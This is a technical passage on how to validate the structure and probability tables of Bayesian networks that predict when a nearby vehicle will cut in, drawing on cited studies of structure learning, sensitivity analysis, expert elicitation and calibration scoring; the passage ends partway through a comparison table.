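BIC = ln L − (k / 2) × ln N

Here L is the probability of the recorded data under the network with its best-fitting tables, k is the number of free parameters, N is the number of cases and ln is the natural logarithm. Higher scores are better. Adding an arrow from drift to indicator raises k from 5 to 7. In 1,053 encounters, of which 1,000 do not end in a cut-in, the arrow adds 17.5 to ln L and 7.0 to the penalty if the counts match the true frequencies, so the graph with the arrow has the higher BIC score. Below about 350 encounters, the penalty is larger than the gain in ln L, and the incorrect graph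 without the arrow would typically score higher.

BIC also does not weight errors by their consequences. The two signs occur together in only about 3% of encounters, but those are the encounters in which the car brakes hard. A safety team therefore has reason to test that missing arrow directly, whatever the total score.

### Different graphs can fit equally well

Some errors in a graph cannot be detected from observational data. For example, the original cut-in network could be redrawn as a chain, with arrows from "drift" to "will cut in" and from "will cut in" to "indicator". In the new tables, the probability of drift would be 8.75%, and the probability of a cut-in would be 45.7% after drift and 1.1% without it. The indicator's table would stay the same. Both networks give a 25.6% posterior probability of a cut-in when a vehicle drifts without indicating, and they also agree for every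 other combination of drift and indicator.

Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. They can fit any data set equally well, and BIC gives them equal scores. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are nodes with arrows from two parents that have no arrow between them. Colliders leave a pattern in data because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. For example, if a car won't start and the battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. Learning algorithms use this pattern to work out the direction of some arrows.

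The modeller can use any of the equivalent graphs for passive prediction, but the choice matters when predicting the effect of an intervention. Suppose manufacturers install lane-keeping systems that stop vehicles from drifting. In the original network, drift is a sign of an approaching cut-in, so preventing it leaves cut-ins at 5% and removes the car's best warning. In the chain, drift leads to cut-ins, so preventing it would reduce them to 1.1%. Recordings from before the change cannot distinguish the two networks.

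Common sense can settle the direction of the arrow between deciding to change lanes and drifting, because drivers usually decide before they drift. The direction is less obvious between the car's slowing and the other vehicle's cut-in. Slowing may open a gap that the other driver moves into, or the human driver in the recording may have slowed because a cut-in looked likely. Both may also depend on a third factor, such as a slow lorry blocking the other vehicle. Suppose there is such a lorry in 10% of encounters, and that slowing has no effect on cut-ins. With a lorry, the human driver slows in 60% of encounters and the other vehicle cuts in during 30%. Without one, the figures are 5% and 2.2%. The recordings will still show cut-ins in 18.1% of the encounters where the driver slowed and 3.4% of the others.

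The 18.1% is correct as a prediction of what follows when a human driver slows. It is badly wrong as an estimate of what would happen if an automated car slowed in every encounter. Pearl's theory of causation separates the two by writing do(slow) for an action that somebody imposes whatever the circumstances. If the lorry is the only common cause, its effect follows from a weighted average:

P(cut-in | do(slow)) = P(cut-in | slow, lorry) × P(lorry) + P(cut-in | slow, no lorry) × P(no lorry)

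This gives 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.022 × 0.90, or about 5%, and the same calculation for holding speed also gives 5%. If slowing did open an inviting gap, the two results would differ. The calculation doesn't require an experiment, but it is valid only if the recordings include the lorry and the graph's arrows are correct. A decision network built from recordings depends on assumptions like these whenever the car's action can affect what other people do.

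### What the records leave out

If nobody recorded the lorry, it becomes a hidden common cause. Hidden causes can also explain the dependency between drift and indicator. Just under 1% of the drivers who stay in their lane may have begun a lane change, drifting and indicating, and then abandoned it. Adding an arrow between drift and indicator would reproduce the frequencies and correct the posterior. But if drivers abandon the lane change because they notice the car beside them holding its speed, the frequencies will change as soon as that car starts slowing for them. A node for the wish to change lanes would at least let a modeller represent this.

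Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, considered a similar problem in the car's perception. Their experts proposed that traffic density might affect both occlusion, where one object hides another, and how often the system misses an object. If so, traffic density could explain some of the association between occlusion and missed objects. The researchers tested these proposals only for traffic density. The wider choice of candidates they discussed also depended on which conditions occurred often enough and had labelled data, which limits any search for omitted variables in practice.

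Dividing a continuous quantity into a few states can also create dependencies. The node "will cut in" has the same state whether a vehicle is one second or four seconds from cutting in. Suppose half of the cut-ins are imminent, and drift appears in 95% of these and an indicator in 90%. The other half are further off, and drift appears in 65% and an indicator in 30%. Even if the two signs are independent within each half, they are dependent when the halves share a state. Overall, drift still appears in 80% of cut-ins and an indicator in 60%, but 12.5% of cut-ins have neither sign, while the network implies 8%. In 100,000 encounters, that is 625 cut-ins without warning instead of 400.

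The boundaries between states matter too. Koopmann and colleagues note that American meteorologists count rain as heavy above 7.6 mm an hour, whereas the German weather service uses 10 mm. If a modeller sets the limit very low, drizzle and downpours fall into the same state, and the measured effect of heavy rain on braking can disappear.

Selective recording can create a dependency that does not exist on the road. To save storage, a fleet might keep a clip only if the neighbouring vehicle drifted or signalled. Every vehicle in the saved clips that did not drift must then have signalled, so drifting and signalling look strongly dependent even if they are independent in traffic. Crash databases carry the same risk because they include only encounters that ended in a crash. Two conditions that each contribute to crashes can be independent on the road but associated in the crash records.

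A structure that passed its tests in one operating domain can fail in another. Suppose half of all encounters take place at roadworks, where 9% of the vehicles that stay in their lane drift and 3.8% signal. Elsewhere the figures are 1% and 0.2%. The averages are 5% and 2%, as in the original tables, and the signs of a coming cut-in are the same everywhere. Across all roads, drift without a signal precedes a cut-in 25.9% of the time, very close to the network's 25.6%. But the correct figure is 16.3% at roadworks and 62.8% elsewhere, so the network is wrong on both kinds of road. Adding a node for roadworks would fix this. A team that collected data on only one kind of road could not tell from the data that it needed the node, so the model's description should include the conditions under which the data were collected. In the formal definition used by Koopmann and colleagues, a causal graph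 always comes with a context, which is a list of conditions under which the graph applies.

### How well do algorithms find the right graph?

Learning algorithms automate these tests and scores. Constraint-based algorithms such as PC start with every pair of variables connected, remove connections that fail a dependence test, and then determine the directions of as many remaining connections as they can. Score-based algorithms search possible graphs for one with a high score. Researchers usually evaluate both kinds on synthetic data generated from a network with a known graph. This makes it easy to check the learned graph, but the data are unrealistically clean.

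Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, estimated how much testing on clean simulated data overstates the algorithms' accuracy. They generated samples of 100 to 1,000,000 cases from each of six networks, ranging from an 8-node teaching example to a 109-node network for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. They then corrupted the samples in several ways and ran 15 algorithms on both the clean and the corrupted versions. The experiments produced about 10,000 graphs and took seven months of computing time.

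| Damage to the data | What they did | Loss of accuracy in the learned graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Gave each value a 5% or 10% chance of becoming "missing" | 13–18% |
| Incorrect values | Gave each value a 5% or 10% chance of changing to another state | 18–28% |
| Merged states | Combined two states in about 5% or 10% of the variables | Relatively minor |
| Hidden variables | Removed about 5% or 10% of the variables | Relatively minor |
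| All four together | Applied each type, usually at the 5% rate | 30–37% |

A 30–37% loss of accuracy means the tests on clean data overstated accuracy on damaged data by 43–59%. For example, if accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, it has dropped by a third, and the original figure is one and a half times the new one. Across the different kinds of damage, Constantinou and colleagues conclude that traditional synthetic tests may overstate real performance by between 10% and more than 50%.

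That estimate is based on synthetic noise. The program corrupted values at random, regardless of the case or the other variables, but real errors are rarely so random. For instance, a camera might miss indicators mainly in heavy rain, so the quality of the data would depend on the weather. This could mislead an algorithm in ways the experiments did not cover. The small loss from hidden variables also does not show that they are harmless, because those experiments used a different target graph for scoring, with fewer nodes and adjustments for the removed variables.

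Algorithms can also learn the wrong graph from clean data. Tabu search, one of the best-performing algorithms, produced a graph with an error score of 21 from 1,000 clean ALARM cases. This score counts a missing or extra arrow as one error and a reversed arrow as half. It fell to 3 with 100,000 cases but rose to 12 with a million. Tabu search looks more thoroughly than the simpler hill-climbing algorithm for a graph that fits the data well, but hill-climbing ranked slightly higher on all three accuracy measures when the data were damaged, so a better-fitting graph was not necessarily closer to the true one.

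Algorithms also lost credit for a reversed arrow even if the resulting graph was Markov equivalent to the true one, because Constantinou and colleagues wanted graphs that people could use to plan interventions. The losses therefore don't measure how much worse the networks would become at prediction when no one intervenes.

*How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?* (Constantinou, Fenton and Neil, 2018) compares graphs learned by 14 algorithms with graphs drawn by experts. Three of the four cases used real data, covering violence among 386 discharged psychiatric patients, reoffending among 953 released prisoners, and football teams' performance (300 records). The fourth used simulated data on the London housing market. The learned graphs had much higher model-selection scores, but the expert graphs predicted the variables of interest more accurately.

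The explanation given is that small samples distort the scores and lead algorithms to patterns that fit well but are far from the true graph. This is plausible with 386 patients and 52 variables. It is a good reason to use expert knowledge when data are scarce, but a weaker reason to trust experts over a large, well-recorded traffic data set. The real data had no known true graph to compare with, so better predictions don't prove that the experts drew the arrows in the right direction.

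### Causal graphs of driving hazards

Driving researchers have drawn many causal graphs, but the tests of them have mostly been narrower than the graphs. Koopmann and colleagues built a detailed graph for reduced friction between tyre and road, with around 40 variables including weather, road surface, tyre type and speed. It leads to a measure of how much braking and steering the driving task requires compared with how much the road allows. A program used the arrows to determine that nine variables, including tyre pressure and wheel slip, would be enough to estimate the effect of low friction without bias from common causes. A team can use this result to decide what to record, provided that the arrows are right. Koopmann and colleagues left filling the graph with data to future work.

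Measures of fit were calculated on a small invented example, in which an expert's model of heavy rain had the wrong causes but the right overall frequency of rain. Comparing the frequencies gave a difference of zero, so that check missed the error. A measure that included the dependencies gave 0.0141, and one based on the strength of causal influences gave 0.0181. Both values reflected the error, but nobody has yet established how large a value should lead a team to reject a graph. Koopmann, Putze and colleagues (2025) keep low friction as the main example in the journal version of the work, with its effect on braking as the outcome.

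The friction graph also applies only when no other vehicle affects what the car does. Koopmann and colleagues expect that adding other road users would tend to create cycles in the graph, since drivers react to each other, and that modellers would then have to represent time explicitly. A graph for cut-ins cannot avoid this problem, because it models how two drivers interact.

Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, quantified a causal graph using 900 combinations of settings in the driving simulator CARLA. In the simulated scenario, a car with a camera met a cyclist who ignored its right of way. Parked cars that hid the cyclist increased the braking the car needed by an average of 2.01 m/s², and low light increased it by 0.85 m/s² compared with bright light. Heavy rain made almost no difference, and Neurohr concluded that "the simulation fails regarding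 precipitation". CARLA did not implement the causal link from rain, so no number of runs could have revealed rain's influence.

Real crash records make it hard to separate causes. In *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, Schoenawa and Neurohr describe a fatal accident from a German crash database with 16 hazard factors, including night, rain, reduced friction, a vulnerable road user in dark clothing and somebody running a red light. Such a list helps a modeller decide which variables a graph needs, but it cannot show which factors caused the death.

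Larger data sets allow statistical tests. *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) combines expert knowledge with more than 300,000 accident records from Maryland. Its checks include conditional independence tests and recalculating the estimated effects on subsets of the data. The paper says these checks "do not confirm the accuracy of the causal graph". An estimate that is stable across subsets is not an accident of sampling, but it can still be wrong, because a hidden common cause or a bias towards crashes would affect every subset.

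*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) draws a more confident conclusion. It learns one causal graph for each of 200 driving scenarios and treats significant results from a permutation test and a conditional independence test as evidence that the graphs are accurate. Such tests can show that a graph captures the dependencies far better than chance, but they cannot distinguish it from its Markov equivalents, so the direction of some arrows remains uncertain.

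More recent studies of real traffic also don't test causation. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Causal relationship discovery for highway crash analysis using semi-data-driven Bayesian network*, compared their partly data-driven method with hill climbing, the Chow-Liu algorithm (which builds tree-shaped networks) and a logistic model. They report that their method was much easier to interpret and still fitted well, which is useful to a road authority but doesn't establish that the network's arrows are correct. Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, applied the PC algorithm to events from dashcam recordings and checked which arrows reappeared when they resampled the data. They found plausible links between weather, peak hours and traffic density, and offer the system as a source of hypotheses for experts to examine.

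An experiment could settle some of these questions. If a car chose at random between slowing early and holding its speed, the lorry could no longer influence the choice, and any difference in cut-ins would be an effect of slowing. Koopmann and colleagues consider such experiments justifiable in real traffic only if researchers can be reasonably certain that the experiments will not increase the danger. Researchers can run riskier experiments on a track or in simulation, but the results apply to real traffic only if the same causal relationships hold there.

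## Validating the probabilities

A network with the correct arrows can still have the wrong probabilities in its tables. These probabilities come from recorded counts, expert judgement, physical formulas or a mix of these. Each source tends to produce its own kinds of error, so a team checking a table must first find out where every entry came from.

### Where the entries come from

Counting is the simplest way to estimate a probability. If 1,000 recorded vehicles stayed in their lane and 50 of them drifted, the estimate for drift without a cut-in is 5%. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the recorded data most probable. Counting works badly when there are few cases. If a team has recorded 20 motorcycles cutting in and none of them drifted first, the estimate for drift before a motorcycle cuts in is zero. The network will then treat a drifting motorcycle as certain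 to stay in its lane, even if other signs suggest it will cut in.

A Dirichlet prior avoids this by adding imaginary cases to the real ones. For a row with k possible states, the modeller chooses the numbers of imaginary cases a1, ..., ak. If the recorded counts are n1, ..., nk, the estimate for state i is

(ai + ni) / (a1 + ... + ak + n1 + ... + nk)

The weight of a prior needs as much justification as its value, because the weight can change the decision. Suppose an expert puts drift without a cut-in at 5%, and the team treats this opinion as equivalent to 100 cases, 5 with drift and 95 without. The team then records 200 vehicles that stay in their lane, and 16 of them drift. The counts alone give 8%, and the updated estimate is 21/300, or 7.0%. The posterior probability of a cut-in after drift alone is then 19.7%, so the car no longer slows. If the team had treated the opinion as equivalent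 to 400 cases, the estimate would be 6.0% and the car would slow.

Modellers cannot count how often each state of a node occurs if the node is unobservable, like a driver's intention. They often use expectation-maximisation instead, which estimates the missing values from the current probability tables, recalculates the tables from those estimates, and repeats until the tables barely change. The final probabilities depend on the assumed structure and sometimes on the starting values, and modellers cannot check them against direct counts.

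Modellers can fill other probability tables using physical formulas. A car travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of about v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres per second, it can stop within 100 metres only if μ is above 0.46. The probability of stopping within that distance is the probability that μ exceeds 0.46, which a modeller can estimate from road measurements. Even a sound formula can give a wrong entry if the measurements came from dry roads or the formula leaves out the delay before the brakes respond.

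### Rows with too few cases

Tables grow much faster than data sets. Suppose drift depends on whether the vehicle will cut in, three levels of rain, two of lighting, three types of road and four types of vehicle. The table for drift then has 144 rows. With 10,000 recorded encounters, the average row has 69 cases, but the cases are spread very unevenly. Suppose 5% of encounters end in a cut-in, 2% happen in heavy rain, 20% at night and 5% at roadworks, and 2% involve a motorcycle. If these conditions are independent, all five coincide on average once in five million encounters. The row for that combination will almost certainly be empty, although it describes one of the most dangerous situations in the table.

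Medical networks have the same difficulty. Onisko and Druzdzel (2011), in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, used a liver-disease network called Hepar II, which has 2,139 parameters and data from 699 patients. Another of their networks, for interpreting fetal heart rate recordings, has 13,347 parameters and data from 2,126 cases. Each complete record adds one case to one row of every probability table, so common rows can be well supported while many others have no cases.

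In a row with no real cases, the Dirichlet estimate is the prior. A developer can therefore truthfully describe a network as learned from data even when the entries for its most dangerous situations are guesses. Listing the number of real cases beside each row would show which entries have no data behind them. Developers can also remove parents, merge states or use a formula that fills many rows from a few numbers, but each method adds an assumption that needs checking.

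### How a posterior depends on one entry

Nobody can collect plenty of data for every row of a conditional probability table, so it helps to know which entries could change a decision. One-way sensitivity analysis varies one entry at a time and records how a posterior probability changes.

The effect always has a simple form. The probability of any complete combination of values is a product of one entry from each table. If an entry x changes, the other entries in its row have to change too, so that the row still adds up to 100%. The usual convention keeps their proportions to one another the same, which makes each of them a straight-line function of x. No product contains more than one entry from that row, so every product is also a straight-line function of x, and so is any sum of products. A posterior probability is one such sum, over the combinations that include both the event and the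 evidence, divided by another, over all the combinations that include the evidence:

posterior = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2000) gives a proof and a fast way to find the four constants. Earlier methods had to evaluate the network about three times for each entry. The paper's method obtains the functions for every entry by passing information through the junction tree three times in total.

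In the cut-in example, let x be the rate of drift among vehicles that do not cut in. When the car sees drift and no indicator, the product for "will cut in" is 0.016, as before. The other product is 0.95 × x × 0.98, or 0.931x, so

posterior = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.931x)

At the assumed rate of 5%, this is 25.6%. It falls below the 20% threshold for slowing when x exceeds 6.9%, so an error of less than two percentage points in one table entry is enough to make the car hold its speed beside a drifting vehicle.

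The sensitivity value is the slope of the curve at the current value of x. Here it is about 3.8, so a small rise in x lowers the posterior by nearly four times as much. The slope can be a poor guide to larger changes. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2001) gives an example from a network that estimates the stage of oesophageal cancer. One entry is the probability that an ultrasound scan of the neck shows metastases when there are none. Its value is 7%, and for one patient the slope there is only 0.53, which suggests that changing the entry would have little effect. If the entry were 2%, the slope would be 4.74. The paper therefore recommends investigating entries that lie close to the bend in their curve, as well as those with a slope above 1.

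They also define the admissible deviation, which is how far an entry can move in each direction before the most likely diagnosis changes. The same idea applies to actions. The car slows for drift alone when x is between 0.2% and 6.9%, and brakes hard when x is below 0.2%.

Which probabilities can affect a network's output depends on the evidence entered. In the cancer network, 206 of the 932 probabilities could affect the estimated stage before any patient data was entered. With data from 156 real patients, the number varied by patient and reached 826. A team that runs the analysis only before entering patient data can therefore miss most of the probabilities that affect the output in use.

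Varying one entry at a time also misses the combined effect of errors in several entries, as with the farmer's two pregnancy tests. If x is 6% and only 4.3% of vehicles cut in, the posterior for drift alone is 19.6% and the car holds its speed, although it would still slow if only one of these entries were wrong. The method in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives many entries a probability distribution at the same time and calculates how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the result. It cannot yet treat two entries in the same row as uncertain at the same time.

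### How many cases does an entry need?

The sensitivity function turns a vague wish for accuracy into a number of cases. The team needs enough data to distinguish a drift rate of 5% from one of 6.9%. With n independent cases and an estimate p, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 5%, the interval is ±1.87 percentage points when n is about 520. All 520 must be vehicles that stayed in their lane, since x describes only those.

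A sample of 520 cases is a minimum, because if the true rate is exactly 5%, about half of all samples of that size will give an estimate above 5% by chance, and their intervals will extend past 6.9%. With about 1,500 cases, the whole interval would lie below 6.9% in roughly nine samples out of ten.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 520 encounters involve only 52 drivers, with ten encounters each, and some drivers habitually wander in their lane. If the correlation between two encounters with the same driver is 0.3, the 520 encounters provide about as much information as 140 independent ones, and the interval widens to 3.6 points either side. Counting successive video frames of one vehicle as separate cases would overstate the amount of information far more.

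Other rows take much longer to fill. If drift came before 85% of cut-ins instead of 80%, an indicator without drift would be weaker evidence, and the car would no longer slow for it. Distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 250 cut-ins. That is fewer cases than for x, but only one in every 20 encounters is a cut-in, so the team needs about 5,000 encounters.

### Do exact probabilities matter?

Many modellers have believed that Bayesian networks tolerate rough numbers, and there are experiments on both sides.

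An early test used Pathfinder, a system that diagnoses 63 lymphatic diseases. Keung-Chi Ng and Bruce Abramson added random noise to its probabilities and ran 60 cases with known diagnoses through five noisy versions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced correct diagnoses from 98.3% to 70.7%. The result surprised them, and in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder: A Follow-up Study* (1991) they traced much of the drop to how they had added the noise. They had altered probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which stand for certainties, and had added as much noise to a probability of 0.01 as to one of 0.5.

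In the follow-up, they left the zeros and ones alone and added the noise to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes probabilities near 0 and 1 less than those near 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the system got 95.3% right. However, this noise moves a probability of 0.5 by only about one percentage point, compared with five in the first study. A fairer comparison is log-odds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which moves it by about six points. The system still got 90.3% right at that level. So protecting the extreme probabilities helped a great deal, though less than the two figures for 0.05 suggest.

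Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues later tested much heavier noise in networks for medical diagnosis, in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996). A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), describes three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. The mildest noise had a standard deviation of 1 in base-10 log-odds, which typically multiplies or divides the odds by ten, enough to turn a probability of 80% into 29% or 98%. Across 291,200 runs, the average probability the networks gave to the true diagnosis fell only modestly.

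That average is part of the explanation. Henrion and colleagues point out that noise leaves it unchanged if the noisy probabilities are too high as often and by as much as they are too low. For a driving decision, this is a serious weakness in the measure. A faulty cut-in network might, after drift alone, give 45% half of the time and 6.2% the other half. Its average is still 25.6%, so it scores the same as the correct network. But the car holds its speed in half of these encounters, which raises the expected loss per encounter from 0.74 to 0.88 with the losses used earlier.

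Henrion and colleagues acknowledged limits to their result. They generated the test cases from the full network, most influences took one special form, and they expected that networks for prediction might be more sensitive than networks for diagnosis. Kjærulff and van der Gaag objected that averaging hides the variation between cases, where inaccurate entries have their effect. Van der Gaag and Renooij found considerable sensitivity in the oesophageal cancer network.

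In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024), Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the earlier experiment on Hepar II. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, but the order of the most likely diseases changed for individual patients. They then measured the percentage of correct diagnoses in eight medical models. Accuracy fell in all of them as the noise grew, but noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2 in base-10 log-odds made little difference.

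That tolerance does not carry over to the cut-in network. Noise of 0.2 can easily raise the 5% drift rate to 7.7%, and that change alone lowers the posterior from 25.6% to 18.2%, below the 20% threshold for slowing. Nearly a quarter of random draws at this noise level would keep the car from slowing. The medical models had to pick the most likely of several diseases, and in many cases the leading disease was probably well ahead, whereas the car's posterior starts close to its threshold.

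Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, explain the difference mathematically. They prove that, in any network, changing an entry in a yes-or-no variable's table shifts the log-odds of any posterior by no more than it shifts the log-odds of the entry. Lowering the posterior from 25.6% to 20% divides its odds by 1.37, so changing a single entry in the cut-in network cannot stop the car from slowing for drift alone unless the entry's odds change by at least that factor. The bound guarantees that the car will still slow if x is no higher than 6.7%, which is close to the exact limit of 6.9%, and an engineer can calculate the 6.7% figure without running the network.

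The same result shows that a small error in a table entry can do the most damage when the entry is near 0 or 1 and the posterior is in the middle. In an example from Chan and Darwiche, there is smoke in a building but no report of people leaving, and the probability of fire is 25%. Lowering the probability of smoke without a fire from 1% to 0.3% raises the probability of fire to about 50%. A posterior near 0 or 1 barely moves in absolute terms when its odds change, which helps to explain why confident diagnoses held up despite so much noise.

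Very small probabilities pose a separate problem, because one that is rounded to zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. When Onisko and Druzdzel rounded every probability in Hepar II to the nearest tenth, many small ones became zero and the model's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 29.5%. Replacing the new zeros with small positive values brought accuracy back to 58.2%, with little difference between 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

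Those three values may be interchangeable when choosing the most likely disease, but not when weighing the risk of a severe accident. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, stopping is justified at a 1% chance of collision but not at 0.01%. A network can therefore pass a test of diagnostic accuracy while its rare-event probabilities are wrong by a factor of 100.

Together, these experiments support using rough numbers for entries that are far from changing any decision, but only after a sensitivity analysis has identified those entries.

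### Asking experts for probabilities

When a row of a conditional probability table has no data, its probabilities often have to come from an expert. Few experts can fill a large table consistently. If a node and its three parents each have five states, the table has 125 rows and 500 free parameters. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) compares methods that need between 3 and 60 judgements to build a table of this size.

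Their own work is on the ranked-nodes method, which needs four inputs. It suits variables with ordered states such as low, medium and high. The expert gives each parent a weight and says how precisely the parents determine the child. Software then places the states on a scale from 0 to 1, combines the parents' positions, and spreads a bell-shaped distribution around the result.

Suppose a driver's alertness depends on sleep, with weight 3, and experience, with weight 1. The midpoints of low, medium and high are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. For a driver with little sleep and much experience, the weighted average is 1/3, on the border between low and medium alertness. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this driver's row in the probability table is 47.5% low, 47.5% medium and 5% high.

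The method produces smooth tables, which is a drawback when the real relationship is not smooth. A driver who has not slept for two days may be dangerous whatever their experience, but in a weighted average experience always compensates for some of the fatigue. The modeller can handle this by dividing the table into parts with different rules. To detect the problem, Laitila and Virtanen ask the expert for the two most likely states of the child node in extreme situations, and a program then looks for weights that reproduce all the answers. If no such weights exist, either the expert has been inconsistent or the formula is wrong for this table.

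The common method for combining probabilities from several experts is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average. Farr, Mengersen and colleagues (2019) show in *Combining opinions for use in Bayesian Networks* that the result depends on when the averaging happens. In a small example with five experts, averaging the table entries before running the network gives a probability of 59.4%, while running a separate network for each expert and averaging the results gives 62%.

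The gap can be much wider. Suppose one expert puts the probability of drift without a cut-in at 1% and another puts it at 9%. Averaging these entries gives 5%, which leads to the same posterior as before, 25.6%. The experts' separate networks give posteriors of 63.2% and 16.0%, which average 39.6%. Neither average shows that the experts disagree about whether the car should slow.

Farr and colleagues prefer to treat each opinion as an imperfect measurement of one true probability, which gives a range instead of a single figure. They applied this method to part of a network about how passengers find their way through airports, using answers from 99 people. A classical measurement-error model assumes that errors average out to zero, so it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

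Overconfidence is a common shared mistake, in which people tend to give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants. In the 2024 experiments, Onisko and Druzdzel found that noise imitating overconfidence reduced diagnostic accuracy the least, and noise imitating underconfidence reduced it the most. This is less reassuring for a network that triggers actions. If an overconfident expert says that 95% of drivers signal before cutting in, when the true figure is 60%, the posterior for drift alone drops to 4.1%, and the car does not act on the warning.

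Testers can check experts before relying on them by asking questions whose answers only the testers know. Roger Cooke's "classical model" of expert judgement uses such seed questions to give each expert a weight. For instance, the testers might ask for ranges that each have a 90% chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value for about 18 questions out of 20. If only 12 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 2,000 tests.

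Seed questions should resemble the real ones. A team that wants to know how often drivers signal in heavy rain could ask the experts about roads and weather for which it already has recordings. Good answers to those questions are some evidence that the experts' estimates for the missing rows are good too, but weaker evidence when the rows describe situations the experts have never seen.

### A comparison on evacuation data

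In *A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability*, Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini (2020) directly compared probability tables filled by general rules with tables fitted to data. They tested four networks that estimate how often people make errors while evacuating an offshore platform. They had 129 records, each listing the person's type of training, the visibility and the complexity of the situation. An error meant taking longer than a benchmark time to evacuate, spending too long backtracking, or being injured by a hazard.

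Two networks, BN-CREAM and BN-SPARH, took their probabilities from the fixed rules of established methods for human-reliability analysis. A third learned its probability tables entirely from the records. The fourth, BN-SLIM, used a general formula with weights and constants fitted to the records. The last column of the table combines the errors for the three tasks into one distance, and a lower distance is better.

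| Source of the probabilities | Slow evacuation | Too much backtracking | Injury | Distance from observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 63% | 74% | 18% | – |
| Learned from data | 58% | 70% | 17% | 0.065 |
| BN-SLIM (formula fitted to data) | 77% | 81% | 17% | 0.157 |
| BN-SPARH (fixed rules) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 0.430 |
| BN-CREAM (fixed rules) | 13% | 13% | 13% | 0.790 |

The first two networks had an advantage because they were fitted to the same records that provided the observed rates. Abrishami and colleagues therefore fitted them to three quarters of the data and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this four times. The errors of the data-learned network grew noticeably on the new records, while those of BN-SLIM hardly changed, so the team judged BN-SLIM the best overall. But each test quarter had only about 32 records, so an observed rate of 63% is uncertain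 by about 17 percentage points either way, which is more than many of the differences between these two networks.

The fixed-rule networks had another disadvantage, because their rules require eight or nine factors and the records covered only three. Abrishami and colleagues gave equal probabilities to every state of the missing factors. In BN-SPARH, an error is certain if a person is unfit for duty or has inadequate time, so giving these states the same probability as the others raises the estimated chance of error. Abrishami and colleagues warn against applying their results to the original methods, which they had to adapt.

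BN-SLIM also depended on a guess for the probability of injury under the best conditions. Abrishami and colleagues assumed one in a million, because the records contained no such injuries and the formula cannot use a probability of zero. The 129 records are too few to support an estimate that small.

The "human performance data" came from a simulator in which participants moved through a virtual platform towards a lifeboat station. The fires and smoke in their way posed no real danger. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a network fitted to a particular task predicts behaviour in that task better than general rules do. But the 18% injury rate comes from a virtual environment, and someone planning a real evacuation would need records from drills or actual emergencies before using it.

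## Testing predictions and decisions against recorded cases

Small errors in several probability tables can combine, so a team also has to compare the network's posterior probabilities with the known outcomes of recorded cases that were not used to build it. For each case, a program enters the evidence available at the time and stores the resulting probability. The team can then run three separate checks, because a network can pass one and fail another. They test how well the probabilities rank the cases, how closely they match the observed frequencies, and how good the resulting decisions would be.

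### Ranking, calibration and scoring

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of events caught (the sensitivity) against the share of non-events wrongly flagged. In the cut-in network, acting only on drift and indicator together catches 48% of cut-ins and flags 0.1% of the vehicles that stay in their lane. Acting on any drift catches 80% and flags 5%, and acting on either sign catches 92% and flags 6.9%.

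The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen event than to a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The cut-in network has an AUC of 0.942.

The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it does not measure calibration. To check calibration, testers group cases with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the observed frequency. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 5% of vehicles cut in, a network that gave every vehicle a 5% probability of cutting in would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting which ones will.

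Scoring rules combine the two properties in one number. A rule is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Two proper rules are in common use, and for both a lower score is better:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the stated probability of the event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. If a vehicle drifts without signalling, the network gives a 25.6% probability that it will cut in. If the vehicle then cuts in, the Brier penalty is 0.554 and the logarithmic penalty is 1.36. If it stays in its lane, the penalties are 0.065 and 0.30.

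Now suppose that an engineer sets the starting probability of a cut-in at 3% instead of the correct 5%. In 100,000 encounters, the two versions of the network would perform as follows:

| Measure | Starting probability 5% | Starting probability 3% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| Brier score | 0.0213 | 0.0220 |
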